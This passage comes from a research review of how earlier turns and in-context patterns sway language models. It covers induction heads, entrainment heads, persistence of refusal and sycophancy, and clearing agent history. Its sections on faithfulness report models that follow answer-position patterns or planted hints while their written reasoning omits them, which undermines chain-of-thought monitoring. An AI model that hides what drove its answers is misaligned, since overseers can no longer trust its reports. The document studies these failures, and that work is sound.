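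In a chat, the marker before each assistant turn could serve as the repeated "A". After ten replies that begin with "No", an induction head matching that marker would make an eleventh "No" more likely. But the models in Temkit's experiment output "yes" more often after such a history, so something else must also affect the next verdict.

### Repetition loops

Copying can also reinforce itself. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They tested thousands of sentences in a 750-million-parameter model, repeating each one up to 100 times. After one earlier occurrence, more than 90% of the tokens in a sentence were more likely than they had been the first time. Their probability kept rising with further repetitions until it levelled off.

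Each repetition of a sentence made the next one more probable. This happened even with sentences made of random words, but the effect was stronger for sentences that had a high probability to begin with. A model that generates text from its own earlier output is therefore prone to repeating itself, particularly under greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely token and so produces text that is already probable. In one sample, the model wrote over and over that a crater was on the southern edge of the northern highlands. In the human-written training text, only 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before.

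Xu and colleagues did not switch off any heads, so their experiment does not show which parts of the network cause the loops. They changed the training instead. If p_n is a token's probability in the nth repetition of a sentence, their extra training loss is:

- L = −log(1 − |p_n − λp_{n−1}|)

The loss is lowest when p_n = λp_{n−1}. For example, with λ = 0.5, a token's probability should fall from 0.8 in one repetition to 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after. This training greatly reduced the loops without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

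Chat models do not always fall into loops of this kind. When Vo and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same question thirty times, its answers became more varied. But repeating a question differs from repeating a sentence, and GPT-4o also had much more training of other kinds.

### How attention favours common and recent labels

Attention may also explain majority-label and recency bias in few-shot prompts. In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) gave Llama 7B and GPT-J four example sentences labelled "foo" or "bar", followed by a new sentence. Because these labels have no meaning, the models could learn how to use them only from the examples.

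In the heads that mattered most, the value at each label's position mainly encoded which label it was. The query and keys determined how much weight each label received. Yu and Ananiadou propose that this weight depends on how similar the new sentence is to the example before the label, so labels that follow more similar examples contribute more to the head's output.

A common label can win such a vote even when the best match has a different label. Suppose a prompt contains three positive reviews and one negative one, and the new review most resembles the negative one. If the negative review gets twice the weight of each positive one, the totals are 0.4 for "negative" and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 for "positive".

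Recency bias has a different source, the position information in the numbers used to compute queries and keys. This information tends to increase the weight on later labels. When Yu and Ananiadou removed it from the important heads, nearby labels lost weight and distant ones gained it. They attribute the difference that remained to earlier layers.

To test the explanation of majority-label bias, researchers deleted one "foo" example. Total attention to "foo" fell and attention to "bar" rose, as predicted, but this would happen in almost any head because attention weights must add up to 1. Correcting the biases is a better test. Increasing the weight on the rarer label reduced the effect of unbalanced examples on accuracy by 22%, averaged over the two models. Removing the position information reduced the variation between different orders by 17%. These heads seem to cause part of both biases,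 but most of each bias remained after the corrections.

Yu and Ananiadou also report that intervening in 12 heads, about 1% of the total, lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. But those averages come from switching off six heads at a time, either the six that favour "foo" or the six that favour "bar":

| Model and correct label | All heads on | Heads for the correct label off | Heads for the other label off |
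|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, "foo" | 86.0% | 0.01% | 99.3% |
| Llama 7B, "bar" | 89.0% | 35.4% | 99.2% |
| GPT-J, "foo" | 81.4% | 10.6% | 98.9% |
| GPT-J, "bar" | 94.1% | 51.4% | 99.9% |

A model that could no longer learn from the examples would score about 50%. Three of the four scores in the third column are well below that, and all the scores in the last column are close to 100%. Switching off the heads for one label mostly made the models give the other label, whatever the sentence was. The experiment shows that these heads strongly affect which label the models give, but it gives less evidence about how the models match sentences to labels.

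### Heads that copy false labels

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for the point in the network where wrong examples start to affect the answer. In their main test, every example was mislabeled in a consistent way. They applied the network's final step to each intermediate layer's output, which shows what the answer would be if the computation stopped there.

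In the early layers, accuracy was similar after correct and incorrect examples. It then diverged sharply, and after incorrect examples the later layers made it worse. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. To find out which late components were responsible, Halawi and colleagues switched off all the attention heads in the late layers of three models. The table shows average accuracy on 14 datasets:

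| Model | Wrong labels, all heads on | Wrong labels, late heads off | Correct labels, all heads on | Correct labels, late heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 54.2% | 54.1% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 65.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 61.7% | 60.9% |

The late heads clearly mattered in GPT-J. In GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three, switching them off did not help.

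Halawi and colleagues then identified five heads in GPT-J that copied false labels. In a toy task, the prompt's examples labelled tomato, garlic and kale as "sport". When the next word was "beet", these heads gave weight to the labels after the other vegetables and made "sport" more likely. Switching off the five heads closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between the model's accuracy after correct examples and its accuracy after incorrect ones, with little loss of accuracy after correct examples. Switching off five random heads had almost no benefit.

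The researchers chose the heads using only the toy task, so the improvement on 14 other datasets is good evidence that the heads copy labels in general. But switching off the heads left about 60% of the gap, and it closed only 15% when half the labels were wrong. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which studies addition examples whose answers are off by one, found two further groups of heads that help models follow false examples, so other heads may account for some of the remaining gap in GPT-J.

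### Words that become more likely once they appear

Induction heads need a repeated cue, such as a second "Mrs". In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found an effect they call contextual entrainment, which needs no such cue. In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, any token that had appeared in the context became more likely as the next token. Putting "Asia" before "Greece is located on the continent of" makes "Asia" a more likely answer. Even a random word such as "Promotion" becomes a more likely answer when it is placed before a prompt about the colour of a mango.

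These tokens typically started with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the context multiplied that by 10 to 100, to at most about 10%. Entrainment alone should therefore rarely change an answer that the model gives with high confidence, but it matters more when two answers have similar probabilities. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. Relevant statements could also help the model answer correctly. For example, without added context, Llama 3.1 8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football". After a sentence about the language of Russia, its top continuations included "Spanish".

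To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each head a switch and trained the switches to favour the correct answer over the distracting one while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, they found 36 such heads among the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B. A distracting capital ranked about 1,757th among possible next tokens when it was not in the context and 38th when it was. With the 36 heads off, it ranked about 1,290th even when it was in the context. The correct answer ranked first throughout, so in this test turning the heads off made the distracting capital less likely but did not correct any answers. Performance on other tasks fell by no more than about 3%.

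Niu and colleagues found different sets of heads for different kinds of fact, so they concluded that entrainment heads are specific to particular tasks. Two studies from 2026 found more overlap. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) selected 80 heads by searching across 19 kinds of relation together, such as countries and capitals or animals and their classes. Of these, 75 also turned up in at least one search that used a single relation.

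Zheng and Shi measured how far switching off heads undid the distraction. The margin M is the correct answer's score before softmax minus the distracting answer's:

- R = (M with heads off − M with distraction) / (M without distraction − M with distraction)

R = 1 means that switching off the heads restored exactly what the distraction had taken away, and a higher value means that it restored more. The shared heads scored 1.46, the heads found for single relations averaged 1.40, and heads that the single searches rarely found scored 0.08. Switching off the shared heads did less damage to ordinary fact completion. The main results also held in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

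In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) tested whole sentences in 26 models. In six versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, putting a sentence such as "Paris is part of France." before a question about Tokyo made each token of that sentence about 7.5 times as likely in the reply, on average. Switching off 2% to 4% of the attention heads lowered this to about 3 times. Liu and Chu scored each word given the words before it in the same sentence, so induction heads may account for part of the effect from the second word onwards.

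Accuracy recovered much less. The six models answered 77.5% of questions correctly without the extra sentence and 60.7% with it. Switching off the shared heads raised accuracy with the sentence to only 64.5%, recovering less than a quarter of the loss. Entrainment through these heads is therefore only part of why irrelevant sentences lower accuracy.

Training models to follow instructions also helped. The original Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.4% to 44.7% when an unrelated true statement came first, while the instruction-tuned version fell only from 79.2% to 73.0%. Entrainment declined slowly as models got larger. When the sentence in the context was an opinion, each of its tokens became about 50 times as likely in the smallest Qwen3 model and about 28 times as likely in one with 32 billion parameters.

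The 2026 head-removal experiments used open models with at most 9 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024. Outside researchers can't switch off heads in closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, but they can study the sequence of replies these models give.

### Does behaviour persist from turn to turn?

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied whether refusal, sycophancy and hallucination persist during a conversation in *Old Habits Die Hard*. They ran 100 conversations for each combination of model and dataset, with a new question at every turn and the model's own replies in the history. The three open models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B with thinking on, and GPT-OSS-20B. Software classified the replies by looking for key phrases or the right answer, and misclassified about 6.5% of a checked sample.

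A transition matrix shows how often each kind of reply follows each other kind. These are the averages for SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that models are supposed to refuse:

| Previous reply | Next reply refuses | Next reply does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Did not refuse | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The trace is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state:

- Tr(T) = 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57

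If the previous reply made no difference, the model would refuse with the same probability p after either kind of reply, so the two rows would be identical and the trace would be p + (1 − p) = 1. The trace exceeds 1 by the difference between the refusal rates after the two kinds of reply, here 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57. If only the latest reply matters, this difference shrinks to 0.57² = 0.32 after two turns and to about 0.06 after five. Simhi and colleagues found that the latest reply mattered most, though replies two and three turns back had a small additional effect.

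By this measure, refusal persisted most, followed by sycophancy and then hallucination. The table also gives traces from two further tests and the average angle between the model's internal states:

| Behaviour and dataset | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question, Llama only | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 52° |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 42° |
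| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 22° |
| Sycophancy, user wrong but sure | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 25° |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 11° |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 11° |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had traces between 0.99 and 1.40 on the four datasets for sycophancy and hallucination. The researchers left out refusal because the companies' own filters would have affected the results.

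The main traces have a serious confound. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions one after another, which can make replies look persistent even if the model ignores the history. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests on half the topics and 10% on the other half, and that neighbouring requests always share a topic. The chance that it refuses two in a row is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41. Since it refuses half of all requests, the chance of a refusal after a refusal is 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. The chance of an answer after an answer is also 0.82, so the trace is 0.82 + 0.82 = 1.64 even though the history has no influence. Shuffling the questions would reduce the trace to 1.

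Shuffling reduced the traces sharply, from an average of 1.31 to about 1.06. Simhi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models carry less over when the topic keeps changing. That may be true, but separating related questions would produce the same drop. The small excess that remains after shuffling is better evidence of carryover, because neighbouring questions were then unrelated. Refusal no longer stands out in the shuffled results, and hallucination hardly persists.

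In another test, Simhi and colleagues compared Llama's replies to the same question after different kinds of earlier reply. Their reported probabilities give traces between 1.03 and 1.20, so some persistence remains when the question stays the same. But the questions that led to those earlier replies could still differ. A refusal usually follows a more harmful request, and that request may influence the next reply as much as the refusal does. The earlier verdicts in Temkit's experiment had the same problem.

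The evidence that conversation history changes some answers is stronger. Llama gave both kinds of reply to 9% to 33% of the questions that appeared in several conversations, depending on the dataset. The software used greedy decoding, so random word choice cannot explain this. But the result doesn't show that the history made the model repeat its previous behaviour.

The paper has no run in which the models answered each question without any history. Such a run would largely settle whether the persistence comes from the history. Researchers could put the answers in the same order as the conversations and calculate their trace. Any persistence beyond that would have to come from the history.

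Simhi and colleagues also averaged the models' internal states at the first token of each reply, about 85% of the way through the layers, separately for replies with and without the behaviour. The angle between the two averages was largest for refusal and smallest for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between the angle and the trace was 0.78. The conference summary of *Old Habits Die Hard* describes this as a "geometric trap" that makes it hard for a model to change direction.

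The correlation is weaker evidence for a trap than it seems. The 18 points cluster by behaviour, so much of the correlation comes from refusal scoring high on both measures. Refusals often begin with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which could make their internal states easy to tell apart for reasons unrelated to the history. When the researchers shuffled the questions, the angles barely changed but the traces fell, so a large angle is not enough to make a behaviour persist.

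Simhi and colleagues also measured how far the model's internal state turned when it switched behaviour. On average it turned through 77% of the angle between the two states, and they interpret the shortfall as a trace of the previous state. But the turns were least complete for hallucination, the behaviour that persisted least, and almost complete on SORRY-Bench. They call these results mixed and acknowledge that they have not shown causation, which would require changing the internal state directly and checking whether the next reply changed.

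## Does a model reason about the question when a pattern offers the answer?

A model's written reasoning is much easier to read than its attention heads, but it may leave out what influenced the answer, so it may not show whether the model worked on the question. Researchers call written reasoning faithful to the degree that it names those influences. One well-known test of faithfulness uses a label pattern.

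### When the answer is always A

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models solved multiple-choice questions followed by a new one, and reordered the options in the solved examples so that the correct answer was always A. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports that the pattern drew models towards wrong answers and that the models wrote reasoning that justified A without mentioning the pattern. *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (2024) uses a similar arrangement but asks for a single letter, so there is no explanation to check.

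Chua and colleagues print a good example of such reasoning, though the cause was a mislabelled example and not a run of As. GPT-3.5 had to say what was most likely to produce stronger economic growth over time. Two of the options were:

- (C) A falling stock of capital goods.
- (D) Investment tax credits.

The right answer is D. Capital goods are the machines and buildings that businesses use to make things, so a falling stock of them normally means an economy can produce less. But the prompt also contained the same question with C marked as correct, and an instruction to ignore wrong labels.

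In one reply, GPT-3.5 wrote that a falling stock was unlikely to bring growth and that tax credits could, then chose C, the falling stock. In another, it wrote that a falling stock can indicate that businesses are investing in newer, more efficient technology, which raises productivity. That premise is wrong, because buying new machines adds to the stock. But the argument does support C, and a reader who didn't know the term might accept it. The researchers read 46 of GPT-3.5's replies that followed a mislabelled example, and none mentioned the example.

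The same study also examined the arguments in 363 GPT-3.5 replies to biased prompts on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. In 27.2% of the replies, the model gave the biased answer with a coherent argument for it. In another 24.1%, it gave the biased answer, but its argument contradicted that answer or had some other obvious flaw. So the reasoning looked sound in about half of the replies that gave the biased answer.

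The always-A pattern had too little effect on their version of GPT-3.5 to be useful. A more conspicuous pattern had a much larger effect. The researchers put a black square beside the correct option in every example and beside a wrong option in the final question. GPT-3.5 chose that wrong option 64.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% without any bias, and its accuracy fell from 61.7% to 28.2%. None of the 55 replies they read mentioned the squares.

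### A fixed position in front of reasoning models

GPT-3.5 wrote only short explanations. Newer models reason at length, and thinking protected Qwen3 models from the wrong totals in the running-sum task. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested whether seven reasoning models would still follow a pattern in the position of the answers. They used 100 five-option questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Without a pattern, the models got only 8% to 33% right.

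Each prompt began with solved examples. In the baseline, the correct options were in random positions. In the pattern condition, they were all in the same position, either where the final question's right answer was or one position before it. The examples included 150 to 250 words of reasoning, which contained no answer letters and was the same in both conditions. Models saw the examples either in a single prompt or as their own earlier turns, with the reasoning inserted as if they had produced it. The researchers did not run the version with earlier turns on Anthropic's models.

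GPT-5 then read the reasoning behind every answer that had moved to the favoured position and looked for any mention of the pattern, even a dismissive one. The table shows how many of the moved answers came with a mention:

| Model | 8 examples, one prompt | 16 examples, one prompt | Earlier assistant turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 17 | n/a |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | n/a |
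| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 22 | n/a |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2 of 13 | 1 of 13 | 0 of 15 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 17 of 21 | 19 of 22 | 6 of 13 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 of 21 | 1 of 18 | 0 of 28 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 24 | 6 of 26 |

Between 10% and 28% of answers moved to the favoured position. Grok 3 Mini's output mentioned the pattern in 75% of these cases, compared with 5% for the other six models. On a question about the Guarani language, Grok's output said that B had been correct in all the examples and that this might be a coincidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the same pattern, but its output discussed only the content of the options.

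Showing the examples as earlier assistant turns instead of in a single prompt made little difference on average. The four models tested both ways changed about 20 answers in 100 with earlier turns, and 18 or 19 with a single prompt. Kimi and GLM changed more answers with earlier turns, and Grok changed fewer.

GPT-5 probably didn't miss many mentions. A human reader agreed with it on all 15 cases sampled from this experiment. When Duzan and Stickland added four other automatic checks and counted a mention if any of the five found one, the rate for all seven models rose only from 19% to 21%.

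A more serious problem is that some answers may have moved by chance. Many answers to such hard questions are close to guesses, which can change whenever the prompt does. Suppose a model changes its answer to 40% of the questions by chance, and the new answers are spread evenly over the other four options. Then 10 answers in 100 would move to the favoured position even if the pattern had no effect. Repeating the baseline would show how many answers actually move there by chance, but the paper does not report a repeat for this experiment.

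Chance moves also lower the rate of mentions, because a model cannot truthfully credit a pattern that did nothing. If f is the share of answers that moved and c is the share that would have moved by chance, then the largest share of moved answers that could truthfully credit the pattern is:

- (f − c) / f

With f = 15% and c = 10%, this is 33%. The 5% rate for the six quieter models would still be low compared with 33%, but much less strikingly so than compared with 100%.

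The set-up may also have discouraged models from mentioning the pattern. In the single-prompt version, models were instructed to open their reasoning with a phrase about evaluating each option on its merits. A milder opening gave similar results, but it also directed attention to the question. The example reasoning never discussed positions, and models tend to copy the format of earlier text. For the Claude models, the researchers could see only a summary of the thinking, which may have left out a brief mention of the pattern.

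### Hints that models do and do not admit

Chance changes in answers are less of a problem with easier questions. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) used MMLU, where only about 1% to 5% of answers changed by chance. Their hints usually changed 10% to 30% of answers. They also judged faithfulness more strictly, requiring a reply to state that the hint influenced the answer.

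With the black squares, three reasoning models met this standard in 17% (QwQ-32B-Preview), 25% (DeepSeek-R1) and 35% (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) of their changed answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without this kind of reasoning training, met it in 3%. The reasoning models acknowledged the pattern more often, but still didn't in most of their changed answers.

The models acknowledged an influence much less often when it was an answer that appeared to be their own. Chua and Evans planted an answer that the model would not normally give in an earlier assistant turn, then asked the model to reconsider. When the models ended up with the planted answer, QwQ mentioned it as an influence 10% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 6% and Gemini never. The same three models mentioned a Stanford professor's opinion in 47% to 68% of the answers it changed. Chance can't explain the low figures, because even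 if half the changes had happened by chance, the models could still have mentioned the planted answer in the other half.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested a weaker version of this hint on 12 open reasoning models. The prompt included no earlier turn, only a claim that the model had answered the same question in a previous conversation and chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Across 498 questions, the models switched to the claimed answer 650 times. By one measure, their reasoning acknowledged the claim in 35.5% of these cases, the lowest rate among five kinds of written hint. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rate was 16.7%.

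The rate was 68.6% by another measure. The lower figure comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The higher one comes from a program that searched for phrases such as "previous conversation" and sent only the remaining replies to a panel of three models. Many replies probably mentioned the hint without giving it as a reason. The higher figure is therefore a better measure of how often the hint was visible in the text, and the lower one of how often replies gave it as a reason for the answer.

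Another of Young's conditions gives a rough idea of how many changes happened by chance. It only moved the chosen wrong option to position A, without adding any text. Each prompt contained a single question, so there was no pattern of As to follow. In the same number of runs, 186 answers changed to the wrong option. If about as many of the 650 changes would have happened without the hint, a model could truthfully have credited the hint for up to 71% of them.

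The wording of a hint also affects how often a model acknowledges it. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young used the same types of hint but made them more explicit and used a different judge. DeepSeek-R1 then acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, so neither of its rates is a fixed property of the model.

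### When the copied answer is correct

In these experiments, the influence of earlier turns was visible because the model's answer changed. If the history leads a model to the right answer, there is no such change to observe.

*Evaluation Hallucination in Multi-Round Incomplete Information Lateral-Driven Reasoning Tasks* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from a puzzle game in which one model, the player, hears a strange story and has up to 50 rounds to work out the explanation by asking questions. GPT-4o was the judge and had been told not to reveal specific information. In one game, the player had to find out why a grandmother forbade apples of certain colours. It gave up and asked for the real reason. The judge explained that she had planted poisonous apples to protect the child from people who meant harm, with a different colour for each group. The player repeated this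 explanation, and the judge congratulated it on guessing correctly.

Across 11 models, 36 of 368 correct answers came after the player got the judge to reveal the solution. The count was 7 of 39 for Llama 3.1 70B, 5 of 62 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0 of 55 for GPT-4o. In 12 of its 21 "correct" games, Llama 3.1 8B instead proposed a new puzzle, answered that one and still got the judge's approval.

Dong and colleagues describe the leaked answers as a shortcut by the player, but the judge is mostly at fault. Asking for the solution after giving up is normal in such a game, and once the judge has revealed it, repeating it is the right reply to anyone who asks. The repeated answer also isn't a history shortcut in the strict sense, since the earlier turn contains the solution to the current question. It shouldn't be scored as a success, because the player hadn't solved anything.

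### Four ways to explain a followed pattern

At least four accounts could explain why a model gives the answer that a pattern suggests:

- It skips the question.
- It reasons about the question, but towards the pattern's answer.
- It uses the pattern to break ties when it is unsure.
- It takes the pattern as a real clue from the person who wrote the prompt.

A model that always skipped the question would nearly always choose the favoured position. In Duzan and Stickland's experiment, a model whose baseline answers were spread evenly over the five positions would already give that answer on 20 questions in 100, so skipping every question would move the other 80. If it skipped only a share s of the questions and answered the rest as before, then:

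- share of answers moved = 0.8s

The observed moves of 10% to 28% give s between about 13% and 35%, or less if some moves happened by chance. Skipping could therefore explain only a minority of the answers.

It may still explain individual replies. When GPT-3.5 argued for tax credits but then chose the falling stock of capital goods, its answer can't have come from that argument. A more general check is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Young describes how Lanham and colleagues (2023) did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. The answers depended on the reasoning considerably more in some tasks than in others.

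The coherent argument for C fits the second account, in which the model reasons but the pattern determines its conclusion. One of DeepSeek-R1's replies in Chua and Evans's experiment shows this unusually clearly. The model had been leaning towards B, noticed that the square marked D, and wrote that it needed "to figure out why". Such replies are the hardest to detect because each step can look like a real attempt to answer the question.

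If models usually had to build a case for the favoured option, though, a pattern should sway them more when it points to the right answer, since better arguments exist for that answer. Duzan and Stickland found no substantial difference between patterns that pointed to right answers and those that pointed to wrong ones. This is only slight evidence that the second account is wrong for their experiment. The questions were so hard that the models may have been unable to tell good arguments from bad ones. The models also already chose the right answer on some questions, so fewer answers could move to it.

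Tie-breaking would easily explain that result, since a tie-breaker can settle a choice whether or not it points to the right answer. It also fits the finding that earlier verdicts shift a model's judgement more on items it is unsure about. But it doesn't explain cases where the model already favoured an answer, at least according to its own text. In Chua and Evans's experiment, QwQ wrote that its analysis suggested A, then chose C because the format indicated C. Gemini wrote that its calculation showed A to be correct and still selected the marked option.

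An outright statement can also change answers that the model otherwise gives consistently. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on questions it had answered correctly in all seven trial runs. Its usual error rate on these was about 1%. A note naming a wrong option, placed after the options, raised the error rate to 21.7%. The same note with a persuasive false argument, placed before the question, raised it to 67.2%. A note is more direct than a run of As, so patterns may not have the same effect. To find out, researchers could ask each question many times without the pattern, then check whether adding the pattern changes only the answers that were already unstable.

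The last account makes following the pattern look quite reasonable. If someone placed the correct options at random, the chance that all eight would share a position is (1/5)⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. A reader could sensibly conclude that the person who wrote the prompt prefers that position. The formula for "yes" and "no" verdicts extends to five positions. If the correct option was in the same place in k of n examples, and every mix of positions seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that it is there again is:

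- (k + 1) / (n + 5)

After 8 examples out of 8, this gives 9/13, or 69%, and after 16 out of 16 it gives 17/21, or 81%. None of the models got more than about a third of these questions right without help, so to maximize their scores they should have followed the pattern almost every time. They followed it much less often, and doubling the number of examples raised the share of moved answers only from 15% to 18%. If the models used the position as a clue, they gave it little weight.

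Some replies treat a pattern as an instruction from the user. In Chua and Evans's experiment, Gemini interpreted the squares as a sign that the user wanted it to follow the format of the examples. On that interpretation, it was following an instruction, as a model does when a user deliberately reverses the labels. Whether this was a history shortcut depends on what the user wanted.

Ni's experiment indirectly supports this by showing that the source of a hint can matter. Attributing the note to the session's organiser or a professor, rather than another participant, raised errors by about 10 points, or by about 25 when the note included a false argument. A model that simply copied the letter would not show this difference. For a label pattern, an equivalent test would tell the model that a program had shuffled the options at random. The answer's position would then carry no information about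 the author's habits, so a model that used it as a clue should stop following the pattern.

An earlier answer can serve as a clue in the same way. Ni also took questions that Qwen3.5-27B got right only some of the time and showed the model its own recorded solution before the misleading note. The note turned 27.6% of right answers into wrong ones without the solution and 1.9% with it. Attributing the same solution to another participant gave almost the same protection. In the city latitude task, a bare letter attributed to another model had no such influence on Gemma 3 12B. This may be because a model can check a worked solution but not a bare letter, although the two models and tasks also differ in other ways.

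Seeing its earlier solution also made the model less likely to correct a wrong answer. When a note gave the right answer, the model corrected its mistake 80.2% of the time if it could not see its earlier solution, but only 23.3% of the time if it could. With no note, it corrected 21.4% of its wrong answers when it was asked the question again without its old solution, and 8.5% when the solution was visible. So the visible solution made the model less likely to work the problem out again, whether or not a new attempt would have helped.

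### What silence in the reasoning can prove

If a pattern moves more answers than chance would, but is rarely mentioned in the reasoning, the reasoning is an incomplete account of at least some answers. Suppose 20 answers in 100 move to the favoured position, chance would have moved 5, and the pattern is mentioned in one reply. The pattern caused about 15 of the moves, so at least 14 answers depended on something missing from the text. Finding out which answers these are would require running each question many times with and without the pattern.

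A model may leave a hint out of its reasoning without hiding anything, because an attention head can make "A" more likely without adding a word about it to the reasoning. Training may also discourage models from mentioning hints. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of replies that gave the same answer, and it strongly favored the ones that did not mention the hint. A model trained on such scores would learn to leave hints out. This evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o stood in for the scoring systems that companies use.

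A model that doesn't mention the pattern may still have reasoned about the question. It can work through all five options, find two of them plausible and choose between them because of the pattern. Its stated reasoning would then describe most of the work accurately but omit the influence that decided the answer. A model may also have no reason to mention a hint that agrees with its own conclusion. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

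Mentioning the pattern doesn't prove that it influenced the answer, either. In the version with eight examples, GPT-5 found mentions of the pattern in about 9% of the replies whose answers had not changed, compared with 19% of those whose answers had. Grok could make the same remark about a possible coincidence before either a changed or an unchanged answer.

How often models appear to acknowledge hints also depends on which text people read. By a rough keyword count, Young found that models acknowledged hints in their thinking about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. If a system drops the thinking between turns, the conversation history may contain no trace of the hint's influence, even if the model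 acknowledged it in its thinking one turn earlier.

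## What reduces reliance on earlier answers?

Developers can remove earlier answers from the context, or train the model to respond to them differently. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, tested both methods on Qwen3-8B, a small model, with thinking off. The model averaged 54.4 out of 100 on eight tasks when it could see its whole history, 68.9 when software regularly cleared old turns, and 72.5 when it also had extra training.

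### Clearing old turns

The tasks required agents to act over many turns and included navigating a maze, doing household chores in a text-based world, shopping online and playing hangman. At each turn, the agent reads an observation, then writes a thought and an action. Wan and colleagues use "conversational inertia" to mean an agent's tendency to imitate its own earlier replies as if they were the solved examples in a few-shot prompt.

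Their measure of inertia uses attention weights. If a model is copying an old reply word by word, the tenth token of the new reply should give a lot of weight to tokens around the tenth position of the old one. For a reply of n tokens, the measure is:

- D = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ Σⱼ α(i → k, j), for positions j within 5 of i

Here α(i → k, j) is the weight that token i of the new reply gives to token j of earlier reply k, averaged over the heads in the last layer. Wan and colleagues call this diagonal attention, because the weights form diagonal lines in a grid of new tokens against old ones. It is an imperfect sign of copying because all the replies have the same format, so tokens in the same position often have the same function even when the agent chooses a new action. Wan and colleagues say they have not proved that diagonal attention causes the errors.

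Their clearing rule has two settings, H and L. The history grows by one round (an observation and a reply) per turn. When it would reach H rounds, the software deletes all but the latest L. The main tests used H = 12 and L = 1. The table compares this with three alternatives:

| Model | Full history | Latest six rounds | Clearing | Clearing with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
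| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

Clearing the history worked better than always keeping the latest six rounds, although both show the agent about the same amount of text on average. In a maze experiment that suggests why, Wan and colleagues scripted the agent's first four moves as a pointless loop (right, left, right, left) and gave it 60 more steps. It scored 3.1 with a six-round history and 32.8 with clearing. The scripted moves soon drop out of a six-round history, but by then the agent has probably made similar moves of its own, so the pattern stays in view. Clearing cuts the history to one round, which removes most of the pattern at once.

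Clearing also lowered diagonal attention by about 7%. This is weak evidence about the cause of the improvement, because clearing leaves fewer old replies to attend to. The rule also deletes the observations and shortens the input, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from removing the replies.

An agent that forgets its history can lose information it needs, such as which cupboards it has already searched. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 62.0 with its full history to 54.5 with clearing on the household tasks, and from 45.5 to 39.8 on the shopping tasks. The best number of rounds to keep also varied. Keeping six rounds after each clearing instead of one lowered Qwen3-8B's average from 68.9 to 62.1. But on BrowseComp, which involves finding obscure facts on the web, a specialised research model scored 29.3 when it kept six rounds and 25.0 when it kept none. A developer can tune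 these settings for one kind of task, but a general chatbot has to handle tasks that favour different settings.

### Why summaries added little

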